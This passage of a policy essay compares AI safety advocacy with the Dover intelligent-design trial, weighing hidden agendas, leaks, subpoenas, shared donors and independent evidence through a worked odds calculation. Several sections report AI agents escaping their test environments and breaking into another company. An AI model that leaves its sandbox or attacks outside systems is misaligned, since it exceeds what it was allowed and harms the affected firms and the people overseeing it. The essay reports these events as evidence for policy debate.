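Candour therefore has to be judged separately for each speaker and listener. A senator can learn from Bourgon's statement what MIRI thinks, but not that the fellow drafting a bill on incident reports in her own office would prefer a halt. Nobody has established how many such fellows there are.

### A stronger reason or a different one

A speaker's omissions also matter. The Dover board said its reason was science education when its real reason was religion, so proof of the religious motive discredited the stated reason.

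An advocate who asks for incident reports because she fears people will lose control of AI is in a different position. If she tells a committee only that AI systems are behaving unpredictably, she has understated her real reason but hasn't substituted another. Someone who later reads her private messages will find that she was more worried than she admitted. The committee may feel misled, and might have wanted to question her about the larger fear, but it would not conclude that she didn't care about accidents.

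The comparison with Dover is closer when a group's public reason has little to do with its private one. Suppose a group campaigns on electricity bills because a poll showed that people dislike them, while its staff care only about extinction. The staff would be using a reason they don't hold, much as the school board did. But higher electricity bills are a real cost that a legislator can look up, whereas the board's stated concern for critical thinking had no comparable substance, because its members could not explain the theory that was supposed to encourage it.

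### Whether the larger aim puts people off

Most people in Dover probably did not object to belief in a creator, since a large majority of Americans told Gallup that God had a part in human origins. The aims in the Wedge Document were disqualifying because the Constitution kept them out of public schools, even if voters supported them. The federal district court quoted the Supreme Court's explanation that official sponsorship of religion sends nonbelievers the message that they are "outsiders, not full members of the political community."

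No constitutional bar of this kind applies to the motives behind an AI law. Nearly every audience also shares the aim of preventing deaths, whereas defeating materialism was the aim of a certain kind of believer.

Some legislators had raised their own fears three months before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), posted by Rep. Min's office, describes a roundtable that a House subcommittee held that April. The discussion turned "toward the existential," though most of the worries the account lists are narrower. One Republican asked about AI-made pornography, and another feared that a model's moral constraints might stop the American military from using lethal force. By September, Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed banning superintelligence outright.

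But people can share an aim and reject the means. A halt to advanced AI might delay new medicines, cost investors a lot of money, and let China take the lead if it did not also stop. An official who thinks the halt would be a disaster will not be reassured to learn that its supporters want to save lives. The Trump administration opposed even an internationally agreed slowdown. Such an audience will in practice reject an advocate for wanting to halt AI, and that wish is also what a cautious advocate is most likely to leave out.

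That official may even be right to vote against a modest rule because of where its sponsors want it to lead. A reporting law creates an office, legal definitions and a store of data, all of which a later Congress could use to impose limits. This objection is not the genetic fallacy, because it concerns the rule's consequences. But she would need some reason to think the rule makes a halt more likely, and a sponsor's hopes are poor evidence of that. The Discovery Institute hoped ten states would teach design theory, and none did. A reporting rule might also reduce the pressure for a halt by reassuring voters that someone is monitoring AI development.

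Critics of effective altruism also object to aims that have nothing to do with AI. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of the movement's members leaned left, and they note that some have advocated open borders. Scribner describes the movement's longtermists, who believe that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority. A conservative legislator may reasonably want to know this about people who advise him. But the Wedge Document included its drafters' moral aims in the same plan as their arguments about biology, and nobody has produced a plan in which a rule about AI accidents is a step towards open borders.

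### What outsiders can check

Supporters of intelligent design admitted before the trial that their research lagged behind their publicity. A school board member who stopped trusting them had almost no other evidence to judge by. With AI, the amount of independent evidence depends on which claim an advocate is making.

People who had no wish to support claims about how existing AI systems behave have now provided a good deal of evidence for them. *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes letters in which 51 House Democrats asked both companies how their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other firms. OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed their incident themselves. Companies have many reasons to exaggerate what their products can do, but admitting that those products broke into another business harms the company. The open letter of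 July 2026 is weaker evidence because it reports opinions, but its signers worked for the companies they wanted the government to be able to slow down. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among them.

The claim that AI might kill everyone is harder to check. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's case against that claim as a chain of premises. He argues that a claim without a testable hypothesis is religious speculation, and that extraordinary claims need extraordinary proof. He also sees a contradiction in an AI that is clever enough to destroy the world but so limited that a bug or a badly worded rule could send it astray.

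A system can be very capable and still pursue something its makers did not intend, so the contradiction is not real. OpenAI's agents, for example, were skilled enough to leave their test and attack an outside company. Andreessen's point about testing is better, because nobody can run the experiment, and another year of human survival doesn't refute a forecast that puts the chance of extinction at 10%. But parts of the argument lead to predictions that could have failed. If AI agents had never tried to get round their limits as they became more capable, the case for worrying would be much weaker.

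*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) uses this distinction to rank the risks. It calls job losses and the concentration of power observable, and puts misaligned superintelligence on a second, speculative level. It also argues that the "intelligence explosion," in which an AI improves itself faster and faster, has had no empirical support in sixty years. That objection was stronger when it appeared in December 2025 than it was by September 2026, when Axios was reporting large advances within a single year in AI's ability to speed up AI research. Such advances are the first thing anyone expecting an intelligence explosion would have looked for, though they do not establish that one will follow.

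An outsider who wants to check these claims may have to rely on specialists, who have also been accused of having a hidden agenda. In 2026 the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against online censorship, published *The Emerging AI Safety Blob*, a criticism of METR, which evaluates AI systems for companies including Anthropic. The foundation objected that METR's chief executive had advocated open borders and that METR works with RAND. It also compared AI evaluators to the disinformation experts who advised social media companies.

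The chief executive's views on immigration have no bearing on whether a test of an AI system was accurate. A shared donor or a friendly relationship with the company being tested could matter, because an evaluator makes many small choices about what to test and report. The remedy is for evaluators with other backers to repeat the work. Sceptics cannot do that if only one organisation has access to the model, so telling them that outsiders can check the claim means less than it seems to.

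### An illustrative calculation

A made-up example shows how much independent evidence matters. Suppose a legislator thinks there is an even chance that a new AI system can get around its developer's safeguards, so her odds are 1 to 1. An adviser she trusts tells her that it can. She thinks he would be four times as likely to say this if it were true as if it were false, so she multiplies her odds by 4. Her odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80%.

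She then learns that the adviser wants a halt to AI and had kept this from her. She decides that he would have said the same thing whether or not it was true. His testimony now multiplies her odds by 1, so they return to what they were before he testified.

Now suppose she had also seen test results from a laboratory with no connection to him, and that such results were ten times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false. The two factors multiply because neither source depends on the other.

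| Evidence | While she trusts the adviser | After she stops trusting him |
|---|---|---|
| His testimony only | 4 to 1, or 80% | 1 to 1, or 50% |
| His testimony and the tests | 40 to 1, or about 98% | 10 to 1, or about 91% |

Exposure removes the same factor of 4 in both rows, but her belief falls by thirty percentage points when she has only his word and by about seven when she also has the tests.

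Her belief falls to 50% but not below it. Learning that a witness is unreliable removes a reason to believe him, but it isn't a reason to believe the opposite unless he is more likely to make the claim when it is false than when it is true. A legislator who discovers a hidden agenda is therefore mistaken to conclude from it that AI must be safe.

The result also depends on the tests being independent. If she finds that the laboratory shares the adviser's donors and now gives its results a factor of only 2, her odds fall to 2 to 1, a probability of about 67%. The accusation against METR could therefore do more damage than any number of accusations against lobbyists.

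Real listeners do discount what they hear in roughly this way. The psychologists Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken found in 1978 that a speech persuaded people less if they could attribute it to the speaker's bias or a wish to please the audience. But listeners are rarely so precise, and an angry legislator may well reject the tests along with the adviser.

### The climate scientists' emails

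The 2009 leak of climate scientists' emails shows what can happen when the evidence does not depend on the people embarrassed. That November, a few weeks before a United Nations climate summit in Copenhagen, someone posted more than a thousand emails from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit. In the most notorious one, written in 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline."

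Critics read this as a confession that Jones had concealed falling temperatures. The decline was in certain tree-ring measurements, which had stopped matching thermometers after about 1960. Jones had replaced the later tree-ring data with thermometer readings in a graph for the cover of a report.

Several inquiries followed in Britain and the United States. The most thorough British one, led by the former civil servant Muir Russell, reported in July 2010 that it did not doubt the scientists' "rigour and honesty." It also found that they had not been open enough about their work, and that the 1999 graph was misleading because it did not explain the substitution. Russell's team downloaded public temperature records, wrote its own program in less than two days, and got a trend much like the unit's. In 2011 a Berkeley group led by Richard Muller, a physicist who had criticised climate researchers,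 also found about the same warming on land.

Public opinion was less steady. Anthony Leiserowitz and his colleagues found that the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in November 2008 to 57% in January 2010. Trust in scientists also fell, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views. They concluded that the emails had contributed, but also pointed to the recession, unusual weather and reduced news coverage. By September 2012, 70% of Americans again thought global warming was happening.

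The scientists had managed their message and resisted sharing data, but no inquiry found that they were pursuing some other goal, so the case differs from Dover here too. Their results could also be reproduced with two days of programming, while intelligent design's supporters had no comparable body of results to reproduce. The drop in public belief is still a warning, because fourteen points is a large fall when the temperature record had not changed.

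Claims about the misbehaviour of existing AI systems resemble the temperature record in this respect, at least where outsiders can obtain the systems, but forecasts of extinction do not. An embarrassing leak about the forecasters would do more damage, because much of the public's confidence in the numbers depends on the forecasters' judgement.

### Plans, leaks and subpoenas

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the AI safety movement for avoiding extinction, looks quite like the Wedge Document. It has three phases. In Phase 0, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. In Phase 1, international institutions would keep those controls from collapsing under rivalry between states. Phase 2 would develop the science needed for powerful AI that stays under human control.

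The comparison fails on the order of the steps. The Wedge Document's three phases began with scholarship and ended with confrontation. *A Narrow Path* puts its most drastic demand first, and it was posted online with a summary addressed to policymakers, so it could hardly serve as a moderate cover for a larger goal.

The essay on slowing superintelligence that appeared in July 2026 was just as public. Its six authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen. Axios reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's previous essay, *AI 2027*, so he would not have needed a leak to learn what they feared.

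Published plans cannot prove that no private ones exist. In the Dover case, the best evidence, the drafts of *Of Pandas and People*, came out only under subpoena. No court has examined the AI safety movement that way, so the lack of a damaging memo is weaker evidence of innocence than it would be after a full search.

Congress has the power to conduct such an inquiry. In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked for answers by the 24th, but they could not compel a reply. Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, explained that putting AI executives under oath depended on the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Their interest so far has been in the companies, including OpenAI and its agents, but their committees can use the same power to question a foundation about its grants.

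Advocates can also be subpoenaed in private lawsuits. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI served subpoenas on several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said OpenAI wanted his messages with California legislators. He called the subpoena intimidation, while OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. AI safety groups therefore have to expect that opponents may one day read what they wrote in private.

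### Who answers for whom

The board had never seen the Wedge Document, but Jones could still use it against them because they had adopted intelligent design by name. Evidence about intelligent design therefore also counted as evidence about their policy.

The reasoning in the Dover case carries over less well to most AI bills, because they state their requirements in the text. Anyone can read a rule that makes companies report accidents, and a regulator would enforce it the same way whether its drafter feared extinction or a leak of customer records. The reasoning would apply better to a law that told companies to follow whatever standards a particular private group might write, or to admit evaluators chosen by that group. Legislators would then be approving requirements that the group had yet to decide, and the group's aims would help show what those requirements might be.

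Political opponents, however, often treat everyone who wants AI rules as part of one project. Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* describes a much less united coalition. It argues that the people who feared extinction first called themselves AI safety advocates, and that groups with smaller concerns then took over the name. Some of the original advocates want alliances of convenience with these groups, and others denounce them as Luddites.

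A parent who campaigns against chatbots for children has not endorsed a twenty-year ban on superintelligence by appearing at a press conference with someone who has. But if her allies never told her they wanted the ban, she may have a grievance of her own, because they would have used her credibility for a goal she had no chance to reject.

Shared donors make the coalition look more unified than it is. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) puts Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety research at $336 million. Wang found that the same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, provides most of the money for the Forecasting Research Institute, where one of the organisers of the July letter is an adviser. The Discovery Institute's center also depended on a few donors with similar beliefs, but it was one organisation with one written strategy. A foundation may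 choose groups that already agree with it, in which case its money supports their work but is not the source of their views.

Sharing a source of money does make the groups' agreement weaker evidence. If five groups with one main donor support a bill, a legislator should not count them as five independent opinions. She should discount agreement on the other side in the same way. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, describe a super PAC that set out to discourage AI regulation and started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman.

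Both movements have also played down old connections. The Discovery Institute's center changed its name and logo, and the Amodeis have denied being effective altruists.

*The soul of EA is in trouble*, an essay that circulated on the effective altruists' own forum, describes a "tidal wave" of people who used to call themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. According to the essay, some feel that the movement pointed them to the right problem and has nothing more to teach them, which is an ordinary change of mind. Others are building political alliances too large to fit comfortably with a "niche ideology," a tactical reason close to the one that critics suspected behind the center's new logo. Someone who says she is not an effective altruist could have either reason, so it would be more informative to ask which policies she would support if she could have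 any of them.

The last resemblance is that both campaigns had allies who said too much, Dover's board members about creationism and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic about extinction. Axios compared reading Hubinger's post to hearing Boeing's head of safety say, just before takeoff, that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

Hubinger's post was consistent with what Anthropic's chief executive had already said in vaguer terms. The Dover board members' remarks showed that science education was not their reason for the policy, whereas Hubinger's post showed that at least some of Anthropic's safety researchers meant their warnings literally. The company then had to explain why it was still building the technology.
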